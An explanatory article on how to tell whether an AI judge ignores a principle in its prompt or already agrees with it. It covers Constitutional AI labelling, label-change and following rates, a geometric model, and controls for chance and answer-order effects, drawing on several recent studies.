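# Does an AI judge ignore a principle or already agree with it?

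## What does it mean when a principle barely changes an AI judge's labels?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. It reads one or two answers and an instruction about what to decide, then returns a label from a small fixed set, such as "A" or "B", pass or fail, or a score from one to five. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) use "judge" only for the model that evaluates the text, not the one that wrote it.

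The instruction normally contains a *principle*, a written criterion such as "choose the more polite answer". Some studies use a rubric (a checklist for one question), a safety policy or an answer key instead. A list of principles is called a *constitution*. Although the principle tells the judge what "better" means, sometimes most of the labels stay the same when an experimenter deletes it or replaces it with another. The judge may have ignored the principle, or it may be inclined to pick the same answers without it.

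### What the labels are for

Developers use a judge's labels both to train models and to evaluate them. Each training example is usually a comparison, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A developer trains a *preference model* on many comparisons so that it can score any single answer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the main model's answers score higher. A judge that supplies these labels is called a *feedback model*, and its preferences carry over to the main model. Developers also use rubric scores directly as rewards on tasks where no program can check the answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the growth of that practice to late 2024 and 2025.

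Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. Lambert puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. That is a problem if the judge skips the principle. Human annotators who misread an instruction tend to misread it in different ways, so some of their errors cancel out, but a single model that skips the instruction may well do so on every comparison in the dataset.

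In evaluation, the judge's label is the final result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes a common setup in which a judge reads a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". Benchmarks then treat this label as ground truth about the agent. If the policy didn't affect the label, the benchmark measured compliance with the judge's own standard of safety.

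### The labelling step of Constitutional AI

The classic case of labelling by principle comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their method has two phases. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the researchers train on the rewrites. The judge comes in during the second phase, which runs like this:

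1. The assistant from the first phase writes two answers to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A program draws one principle at random from a list of 16.
3. The feedback model reads the conversation, that one principle, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The prompt breaks off where the choice of letter should come.
4. The researchers take the probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ that the feedback model assigns to the two options and rescale them to sum to one:

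$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

5. The number $t_A$ becomes the label for answer A, and $1 - t_A$ the label for answer B.

So a label of 0.8 indicates a fairly strong preference for A. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better in training than all-or-nothing ones. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one preference model on both sets. They also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, which Lambert describes as the more common practice now.

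One principle in the list is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Most of the others are also instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical answer, worded differently.

Each comparison was labelled under one principle drawn at random from 16, so each principle was used for about 11,400 comparisons. The dataset therefore doesn't show how the feedback model would have labelled the same two answers under a different principle, or under none. Finding out requires running the judge again. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from all 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than using a single one throughout, which suggests that the choice of principle affected at least some labels, but they report this only as a qualitative impression. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023),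 kept the random draw. It notes that averaging each label over all the principles might give better data, but doesn't try this because it would take too much compute.

A label made this way depends on both the principle and the model that applies it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five open models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, judge whether real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, conclude from similar disagreements that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the model that applies it. A sensitivity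 experiment is meant to measure how much of the label comes from the principle.

### Removing, replacing and rewording

A *low-sensitivity result* is a finding that few labels changed when an experimenter changed the principle. The basic measure is the *label-change rate*, the share of all cases whose label differs before and after the change. There is no agreed threshold for "few", and some studies report a correlation or an accuracy instead of counting changed labels. The experimenter may remove the principle, replace it with a different one, or reword it, and the same low rate means something different in each case.

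In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges increasingly detailed instructions and compared their scores with human scores. For judges of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, now several generations old, more detailed instructions brought the scores little closer to the human ones. The judges may already have agreed with the instructions, since, as Murugadoss and colleagues note, one would expect models trained on human preferences to share people's idea of quality before they read any rubric. That is plausible, but a correlation with human scores can't establish it. A judge that ignored the rubric would also show no improvement, and two sets of scores can match human scores equally well on average while differing on many individual texts.

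Removing a principle may also leave other guidance in the prompt. The prompts in Constitutional AI began with worked examples of the labelling task, each with its own randomly drawn principle. If only the final principle is deleted, the feedback model can still infer from the examples that it should judge harmlessness.

Replacing a principle tests the judge harder, because the new principle sets a different standard. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score summaries separately on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. The four sets of scores correlated far more strongly with each other than human experts' scores did, and the model's scores on one criterion sometimes correlated better with human scores on a different criterion than with human scores on the same one. They saw similar problems in GPT-4. Some overlap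 is legitimate, since a well-written summary is often good in several ways, but the human scores show roughly how much to expect.

A more drastic replacement turns the criterion into its opposite. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a sample of 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. A language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 16.8% of the answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA.

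Prior agreement is a much weaker explanation here, because a judge can't agree with both a criterion and its exact opposite. But a rewritten criterion may not be an exact opposite. In an invented example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "tells the patient to see a doctor" and "tells the patient not to see a doctor", so a judge that returns "fail" both times has made no mistake. Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten criteria by hand, which limits this problem without removing it. The judge is also a small model from 2024, and when they kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, its verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A judge that misses changes in the answers will also miss changes in the criteria, so the cause could simply be that the model is weak.

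When an instruction is only reworded, a judge's labels should rarely change. A sound judge gives the same answer to "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" because they mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, using pairs of instructions like these. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the same prompt is run twice, so the researchers compared each judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the reduction was large enough to matter in practice on two.

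But consistent verdicts under rewording don't show that a judge uses the principle. Weng and colleagues point out that a judge that ignores the policy would also pass a rewording test. When they switched their own judges from a strict safety policy to a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. These judges were small commercial models from 2025 and 2026, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. So low sensitivity is common among AI judges, but not universal.

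### Redundancy and neglect

The two explanations are redundancy and neglect. A judge's *default verdict* is its decision on a case when the principle is absent. The *principle verdict* is the decision the principle requires, which someone has to establish independently of the judge. A principle is *redundant* on a set of cases if the two verdicts match on those cases. A judge *neglects* a principle if its verdict does not depend on the principle's content.

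Two invented principles show the difference. Neither comes from an experiment, and the guesses about how judges would treat them are only guesses.

The first principle is "choose the more polite answer". Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late. One answer explains the delay and apologises. The other gives the same explanation but adds that the customer should have read the tracking page. Most judges would probably choose the apology even without a principle. Developers have trained assistants to be polite for years, and three of the 16 labelling principles in Constitutional AI contain the word "polite". The principle is redundant in cases like this because adding it doesn't change the label.

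The second is "choose the answer that gives facts without advice". Someone asks how fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages differ. One answer explains the difference and stops. The other explains it equally well and then recommends the fixed rate to anyone on a tight budget. Many judges would probably prefer the answer with the recommendation, because it looks more helpful. For those judges, following the principle would change the label. If a judge reads the principle and still picks the recommendation, the unchanged label is a failure. If that keeps happening whatever the principle is, the judge is neglecting it.

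Whether a principle is redundant depends on the cases as much as on its wording. If the judge must choose between a courteous answer with a wrong delivery date and a curt answer with the right one, its default preference may well shift to the curt answer. The politeness principle then conflicts with the default and is no longer redundant. Similarly, the facts-only principle becomes redundant on any set of cases where the advice is terrible. Calling a principle redundant therefore makes little sense without specifying the judge and the cases.

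A judge can both ignore a principle and agree with it, because ignoring it concerns how the judge reaches its verdict. Suppose a judge never uses the politeness principle and picks the polite answer out of habit. Every label is correct, so an observer who sees only the labels would think the judge was following the principle. The problem becomes visible when the developer replaces the principle with "choose the blunter answer" and the judge keeps picking the polite one. Something similar happens with answer keys. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges grade reliably when the key matches their own knowledge, but tend to fall back on that knowledge when the key contradicts it. Testing them only with keys that match their knowledge would not reveal this.

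Neglect can also be partial. A judge may follow a principle on easy cases and drop it on hard ones, or use it only to break ties. Neglect can have more than one cause inside the model, too. The judge may lose track of the principle in a long prompt, or register it but follow a stronger preference. Either way, the verdict stays the same. A low label-change rate can therefore come partly from redundancy and partly from neglect, and you can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributes.

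The difference between ignoring a principle and already agreeing with it matters most in practice when the people who wrote the principle don't control the judge. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, as He and colleagues recount it, about 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them, and the organisers rewrote the statements with enough support as instructions to choose the response that is "more X". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that when an outside body picks the principles, the AI that applies them is supposed to extend that body's judgements, not the designers'. If the judge ignores the principles, its labels reflect its own preferences even though the public's principles are in the prompt, and the developer has to repair or replace it before anyone can say that those principles shaped the model. If the principles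 are redundant, the judge needs no repair because it already favours what the participants asked for, though it's fair to ask whether such principles were worth writing down. A developer who reports only that the public's principles "changed 5% of labels" (an invented figure) has not told the participants whether the judge ignored their principles or already agreed with them.

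## Why can the share of changed labels not settle the question?

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of answers twice, once without a principle and once with it, and 40 labels change. Whether 40 is a good result depends on how many labels the principle required the judge to change, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

A pair is *divergent* if the judge's default verdict differs from the principle verdict. The *divergence rate* $d$ is the share of pairs that are divergent. The *following rate* $s$ is the share of divergent pairs on which the judge, given the principle, returns the principle verdict. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that there are only two labels, that the judge always gives the same label to the same prompt, and that it never abandons a default verdict the principle supports. A label then changes only when the pair is divergent and the judge follows the principle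 on it, so the label-change rate $c$ is a product:

$$c = d \times s$$

The share of changed labels is the product of two unknown numbers, so measuring it can't determine both. Testing a million pairs would only make the estimate of that product more precise. Real judges also change labels by chance more often than these assumptions allow, and an estimate has to account for those changes.

### Forty changed labels

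The politeness principle and the facts-only principle can both produce the 40 changed labels. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the judge's default already picks the more polite answer in 960 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 40 pairs are divergent, and the judge switches on all of them, so $d = 0.04$ and $s = 1$. With the facts-only principle, 400 pairs are divergent because the default picks the answer with advice. The judge switches on 40 of those, so $d = 0.40$ and $s = 0.10$. The label-change rate is 4% for both principles, even though all the politeness labels are now correct and 360 of the facts-only labels are still wrong.

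Many other combinations of $d$ and $s$ are possible. Neither can exceed 1, so neither can be smaller than $c$. If 4% of labels change, the following rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 100%, and the number of wrong labels anywhere from 0 to 960. A high label-change rate narrows the range. If 700 labels had changed, the following rate would be at least 70%, which would rule out neglect as long as the assumptions hold.

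### What independent principle verdicts add

Now suppose someone has worked out the principle verdict for every pair without consulting the judge. The researcher can then count how many labels are correct, both before and after adding the principle. Without the principle, the judge agrees with the principle verdicts on the non-divergent pairs only, a share of $1 - d$. With it, the judge also gets the divergent pairs on which it follows the principle:

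$$\text{agreement} = (1 - d) + ds$$

| | Politeness | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent pairs | 40 | 400 |
| Changed labels | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement without the principle | 96% | 60% |
| Agreement with the principle | 100% | 64% |
| Following rate | 100% | 10% |

Agreement rises by four points in both columns because the rise, like the label-change rate, equals $ds$. A researcher who reports only the improvement is therefore reporting the label-change rate again. The columns differ in their starting level of agreement, which determines how much room there was for improvement. Dividing the improvement by that room gives a following rate of 4 out of 4 for politeness and 4 out of 40 for facts only.

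High agreement when the principle is in place doesn't prove that the judge follows it either. A judge that ignores the politeness principle still scores 96%, because its default labels already agree with the principle that often. On the facts-only pairs, a judge must follow the principle on 90% of the divergent pairs to reach 96%. The simplest fix is to test only on divergent pairs, though these must first be found or built. Then $d = 1$, and the label-change rate equals the rate at which the judge follows the principle.

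All of this assumes that a principle verdict exists for every pair, which isn't always true when a rubric has several criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and is very short. Each answer passes two of the four criteria, and the rubric doesn't specify how to weight them. One permissible weighting favours the longer answer by 0.70 to 0.30, and another favours the shorter answer by the same margin. Even if a judge and a human pick the same winner here, the rubric doesn't support their choice.

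AI judges often pick a winner even when the principle doesn't decide between two responses. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off, the exact outcome on every criterion and told them to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted. The models made no mistakes on pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with one, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, so this failure may be disappearing. It still matters for counting changed labels, because a pair the principle doesn't decide is neither divergent nor non-divergent. A researcher who uses a human's choice as the verdict for such a pair will credit or blame the judge for something the principle doesn't settle.

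Even when the principle does decide which answer is better, the result can depend on whose reading of the answers it is applied to. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to human scores on individual criteria and compared the result with a rater's overall choice. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule disagreed with that choice 0.6% of the time when it used the rater's own scores and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of other raters. The test used no language model, and the rule ran without error both times. So a judge could apply a principle faithfully and still appear to get more than a quarter of the verdicts wrong, if those verdicts come from one person who reads the answers differently.

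### Replacing one principle with another

Some experiments replace principle A with principle B, instead of removing A, and count the labels that change. This count has a different meaning, because a judge that follows both principles perfectly changes its label exactly where A and B disagree, whatever its verdict would be without a principle.

With two labels, A and B disagree on a pair when one of them departs from the default and the other doesn't. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their divergence rates and $d_{\text{both}}$ is the share of pairs on which both depart from the default, then

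$$d_{AB} = d_A + d_B - 2\,d_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the principles "choose the answer that gives facts without advice" and "choose the answer that doesn't recommend a course of action" each give a different label from the default on 400 of 1,000 pairs, and 380 of those pairs are the same. A judge that follows both principles perfectly changes only 40 labels when one replaces the other, although deleting either would change 400. Most of the 16 labelling principles in Constitutional AI are similarly close in meaning, so swapping them could change few labels even if the feedback model followed each one exactly.

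A large share of changed labels can also mislead. If A is redundant and B isn't, a swap can change hundreds of labels. That is good evidence that the judge responds to B, but it leaves open whether the judge ever used A.

If a test swaps a principle for its exact opposite, the two principles disagree on every pair, and exactly one of them contradicts the default each time. The label-change rate is then an average of the two following rates, weighted by how often each principle contradicts the default. This makes the reversal test by Bagaria and colleagues more informative than an ordinary swap. If their rewritten criteria had all been exact opposites, the 16.8% of verdicts that reversed on Gemma's answers would mean a following rate of about 17%.

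### The argument as geometry

The same ambiguity appears in a mathematical model of how a constitution works inside a language model. In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks why a model can improve by training on its own judgments under a constitution, when no new information enters the system. Young argues that pretraining encodes human values in the model's internal representations, that the model makes little use of them when it generates text, and that the constitution brings them into use.

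In Young's model, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a representation $h(x,y)$, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. A constitution $c$ selects a direction $v_c$ in that space. The judge scores each answer by how far it lies along the direction, and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\langle h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2),\, v_c\rangle\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Different constitutions select different directions.

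Young doesn't calculate how many labels change when the direction changes. That takes a further derivation with some extra assumptions. Suppose the judge uses a default direction $u$ when there is no principle, and always picks the answer with the higher score. The label then depends only on whether $z$, the difference between the two representations, points along the direction or against it. Suppose too that $z$ has an isotropic Gaussian distribution, so it is equally likely to point in any direction, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $u$ and $v_c$.

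Only the plane that contains $u$ and $v_c$ matters, because nothing outside it affects either score. In that plane, $z$ is equally likely to point any way around the circle. The two rules give different labels when $z$ falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle $\theta$. Together the wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$, so the share of pairs with different labels is

$$\frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

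The formula is standard in learning theory. It appears in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) for points spread uniformly over a sphere. It also holds for the Gaussian because the length of $z$ never affects the label, as *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (2013) notes.

Even at a cosine of 0.95, two directions are about 18 degrees apart, and the two rules disagree on about 10% of pairs. A label-change rate of 4% corresponds to an angle of 7.2 degrees between the judge's default direction and the direction it uses when the principle is in the prompt. Whether the judge followed the principle depends on a third direction, the one that matches the principle. In the politeness example, that direction is 7.2 degrees from the default, and the judge turns all the way to it. In the facts-only example, it is 72 degrees from the default,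 and the judge turns only 7.2 degrees toward it, a tenth of the way, which again gives a following rate of 10%. The share of changed labels is 4% in both examples, so it can't distinguish between them.

The exact figure of $\theta/\pi$ requires the even spread. Young assumes only the weaker condition that the representations have equal variance in every direction. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, study a broader family of distributions, which includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex shape. They prove that if a distribution in this family has mean zero and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction, the share of disagreements is at least some constant times the angle. So a wide angle still guarantees that a fair number of labels differ, but it doesn't determine exactly how many.

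A more serious gap is that the default direction in Young's model describes which answers a language model tends to *write*. A judge asked which of two answers is better may use a different direction. In Young's worked example, the writing direction and the constitution's direction are about 66 degrees apart, but this doesn't show that adding the constitution would change 37% of a judge's labels.

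The model is also an idealisation, as Young says. It treats safety as a linear function of the representation, doesn't explain how the words of a constitution select a direction, and comes with no new experiments. It also fails for qualities that are best in moderation, such as formality or level of detail, because no single direction always means "better".

### A 2024 test of evaluation instructions

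Murugadoss and colleagues set out to learn whether judges follow their instructions or fall back on a preference for good writing that they picked up in training. They used eight datasets of texts that people had already scored, including news summaries, stories, conversations and step-by-step reasoning, with 34 criteria in all. They scored the texts in four ways, from the least instruction to the most:

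1. No prompt. The researchers used the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text.
2. A generic request to rate the quality of the response from 1 to 5.
3. The same request with the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", but no definition.
4. The full rubric, with a definition and usually a description of each score, taken from the guidelines for the human annotators.

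In the three prompted settings, each judge scored every text 20 times, with a little randomness, and Murugadoss and colleagues averaged the scores. They then calculated the correlation with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. These are the averages for the six judges that ran in all three prompted settings:

| Judge | Generic request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
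|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion helped a little and defining it added almost nothing. Murugadoss and colleagues read this as redundancy.

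The correlations can't establish that, or even show how many scores changed. If the rubric led a judge to lower every score by half a point, every score would change but the correlation would stay the same.

The human scores do help, because they are a reasonable stand-in for principle verdicts and show the starting level of agreement as well as any improvement. If the rubric were redundant, the correlation with human scores should start high and stay there. Averaged over the judges, the correlation for completeness does so, at 0.708, 0.707 and 0.707 across the three prompted settings. The correlation for fluency is just as flat but much lower, at 0.310, 0.314 and 0.312. With such a poor match, it's hard to argue that the judges were already using the annotators' definition of fluency. They may have ignored the definition or applied it badly, or the annotators' own scores may have been too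 noisy for any judge to match much better. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The judges did respond to some instructions. On harmlessness, their correlation with human scores rose from 0.486 with the generic request to 0.749 with the criterion's name and 0.928 with the full rubric. Their default seems to have differed from the rubric, and they followed the rubric. This result calls for caution, though, because perplexity alone correlated perfectly with the human harmlessness scores. Real texts almost never produce a perfect correlation, so the number of items may have been very small.

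The perplexity setting is also relevant to Young's model, because it measures roughly what the writing direction describes. On groundedness, Llama 3 70B's perplexity had a correlation of only 0.084 with the human scores, compared with 0.301 for its answers to the generic request. Evidently, a model's preferences as a judge can be quite different from what it tends to write.

The study does not count divergent cases, in which the instructions contradict the model's prior judgments. Murugadoss and colleagues mention such instructions but leave them to future work. Their data may already contain some useful cases, since the generic request may have produced scores far from the human ones for some texts. If the full rubric moved those scores toward the human ones, the judges were following it. An average over all the texts mixes these cases with the many whose scores needed no correction.

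### Other test sets, other answers

A year later, a similar experiment found judges considerably more sensitive to removing the criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used a benchmark with detailed, handwritten criteria and removed them from the prompt. The correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama 3.1 70B. The judges are closely related to those in the 2024 study, so the test set is a likely reason for the difference. Detailed criteria written for particular tasks probably differ from the standards a judge applies by default more often than "fluency" does.

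These drops may understate what the criteria contribute, because the prompt still contained a model answer. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the model answer as well, the correlations fell to 0.487 and 0.346. For both judges, this loss was larger than the sum of the losses from removing each part separately, so when only one part was removed, the other made up for some of the loss.

With the reasoning models of 2026, agreement with human ratings is sometimes so high from the start that more detailed instructions can hardly raise it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of instruction. When the models rated the sentiment of a sentence, their agreement with human ratings was between 0.963 and 0.964 (1 is perfect) at every level. Redundancy is a much better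 explanation here than it was for fluency in 2024. But the 96% problem from the politeness example applies here too. A judge that skipped the detailed instructions would have done about equally well, so the result can't show that these judges read them.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges mark answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. More detailed prompts rarely changed the accuracy, but they did change the kind of mistake. The share of errors that consisted of accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Some verdicts must have moved toward the truth and others away from it, which breaks the assumption that a judge never abandons a correct default. If $e$ is the share of non-divergent cases on which the judge switches anyway, the two measures come apart:

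$$c = ds + (1-d)e \qquad\qquad \text{gain in agreement} = ds - (1-d)e$$

Accuracy can then stay the same while many labels change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore also report a "switch rate", which is a label-change rate. However, their accuracy figures aren't independent of the judges under test. For 553 of the 600 items, the "true" verdict was the one that at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups had given, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would count as correct.

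Significance tests can't settle the question either. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether edits to a rubric change a judge's agreement with human scores by more than chance would. On one set of student essays, they cut the worked examples in the rubric from ten or more to three. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores fell from 0.437 to 0.387, while Llama 3.1 70B's barely changed, from 0.576 to 0.571. The small change could mean that Llama didn't need the extra examples or that it ignored them.

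## What would the judge decide without the principle?

Whether a case is divergent depends on the judge's default verdict, so a researcher has to measure that verdict first. Deleting the principle and running the judge again isn't enough, because the prompt still has to contain some question, and the wording of that question affects the verdict. Chance and the order of the two answers also affect it.

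### Three prompts without the principle

The simplest prompt is just "Which response is better?", which leaves the judge to decide what "better" means. Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge picks a winner by adding a value judgement nobody wrote down. They had conflicting criteria in mind, but a bare prompt has no criteria, so the judge supplies the whole standard. That is useful here because the researcher wants to measure that unstated standard.

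The standard can shift with small changes in the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini with two prompts that both asked for an impartial comparison, one of them with step-by-step instructions. Each judge compared ten pairs of answers 20 times under each prompt. The two prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. This is a harsh test because the answers in each pair were close in quality, but there is no more reason to treat one prompt as neutral than the other.

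A prompt that asks for the most helpful answer already contains a principle, and so do many prompts that look neutral. The prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tells the judge to be impartial and objective and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A similar prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) adds "ethicality". If a researcher uses that second prompt as the baseline and adds "choose the more ethical answer", few labels are likely to change. The principle would look redundant, but only because the baseline already contained it. The second prompt is still the right baseline for a developer who already uses it and wants to know what adding a principle would change.

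The third option is a *placebo principle*, an instruction with the same form and length as the real one but no bearing on the cases. For example, the judge could be told to "choose the answer that spells the names of rivers correctly" when none of the answers mention rivers. Any extra instruction can change labels because it makes the prompt longer or more formal. If 40 labels in 1,000 change with the politeness principle and 30 change with the river principle (both figures invented), most of those 40 changes may have nothing to do with politeness.

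The closest evidence that this matters comes from placebos for other parts of the prompt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge used a source document to look for errors in an answer. When the experimenters swapped in another item's source, matched for task and length, the judge still flagged more text, and some of the extra flags fell on real errors by chance. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test that put irrelevant labels on two answers from the same model. Under the baseline prompt, verdicts shifted by 0.42 for a Gemma judge and 0.49 for a Mistral judge toward the side the label favoured. Under another prompt the shift was at most 0.01, so a placebo effect measured with one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

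A placebo principle isn't neutral either. The judge still has to return a label, and it may treat a principle about careful spelling as a hint to prefer careful answers in general. Using several unrelated placebos makes it easier to spot one that biases the labels.

### Chance and position

In the main experiment, Yagubyan asked the two judges "Which response is better?" 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for that pair. The average was 23.6% in about half of the pairs and 2.9% in the rest.

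These figures understate the problem for a label-change experiment, which compares one run with another. If a share $f$ of runs go against the majority and there are only two labels, two separate runs disagree with probability

$$2f(1-f)$$

With $f = 0.2$, a judge that completely ignored a principle would still change its label on about 32% of such pairs between one run without the principle and one run with it.

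Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, cut the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation on the provider's side, but the protocol also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position effects may have caused some of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to compare two statements, and the same statement won 98.6% of the time.

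Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal a position effect, though, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, including leading models from early 2026 with their reasoning switched off. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also the most affected by position. The first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points away from an even split. The gap was 8 points for GPT-5.4 and less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.6.

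The control is to show the judge every pair in both orders. If it picks the same answer each time, that answer is its default. If it picks the same position each time, it has no clear default on that pair. The researcher has to check each pair separately, because an even split between positions overall can hide a lot of switching. In one of the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs*, reversing the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs, but the model had almost no overall lean toward either position because the changes in the two directions cancelled out.

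A researcher also can't rely on someone else's test to determine a judge's position effect. Norman and colleagues found only a modest effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 on general chat questions, about 4 points from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising. On average, 31% of their decisions were inconsistent after the answers were swapped, and the rate was 24% for the most consistent judge.

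### Recording the default as a probability

Both controls produce several verdicts per pair, and a researcher could reduce them to one label by majority vote. It is better to keep the probability. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge picks answer X when X comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when X comes second. The default is then

$$p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

and the gap $p_1 - p_2$ measures the position effect. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a default of 0.85, a fairly firm preference for X. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, which is no preference at all, even though the judge looked confident both times.

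A sensitivity test needs the judge's probability because a single label doesn't show how much a principle changed the judgment. If a principle moves the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes even though the effect is tiny. If another principle moves it from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same despite a large effect. The probability also shows which cases can confidently be called divergent. When the probability without the principle is near 0.5, the judge neither agrees nor disagrees with the principle, so a single label would classify the case as divergent or not by chance.

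Majority labels also take many runs. On Yagubyan's pairs, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Much of that effort goes into naming a winner on pairs where the judge has hardly any preference, and an estimate of "about 0.5" is good enough for those.

Instead of counting verdicts over many runs, researchers can read the probability from the model's output probabilities, as Bai and colleagues did for their training labels. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open judges returned a single letter under both orders and three sets of instructions, and the researchers converted every probability so that it referred to the same answer. Reading the probabilities takes fewer runs, but Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their study don't expose them. The method also works poorly for a judge that reasons in writing first, because that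 reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge gives it, and another run might have led to the other answer.

### Default readings of a rule

A judge can also have a default about what a rule means. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. He and colleagues measured this kind of default with their 56 rules and five open models, which were Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model judged whether a response complied with a rule under three conditions:

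1. with the rule and no advice on how to interpret it,
2. with an instruction to read the rule broadly, modelled on the legal approach that looks to a law's purpose,
3. with an instruction to read it narrowly, modelled on the approach that keeps to the text.

He and colleagues then kept only the conversations on which the broad and narrow readings gave opposite verdicts. They scored each conversation +1 if the uninstructed verdict matched the broad reading and −1 if it matched the narrow one. The *default leaning* is the average of these scores.

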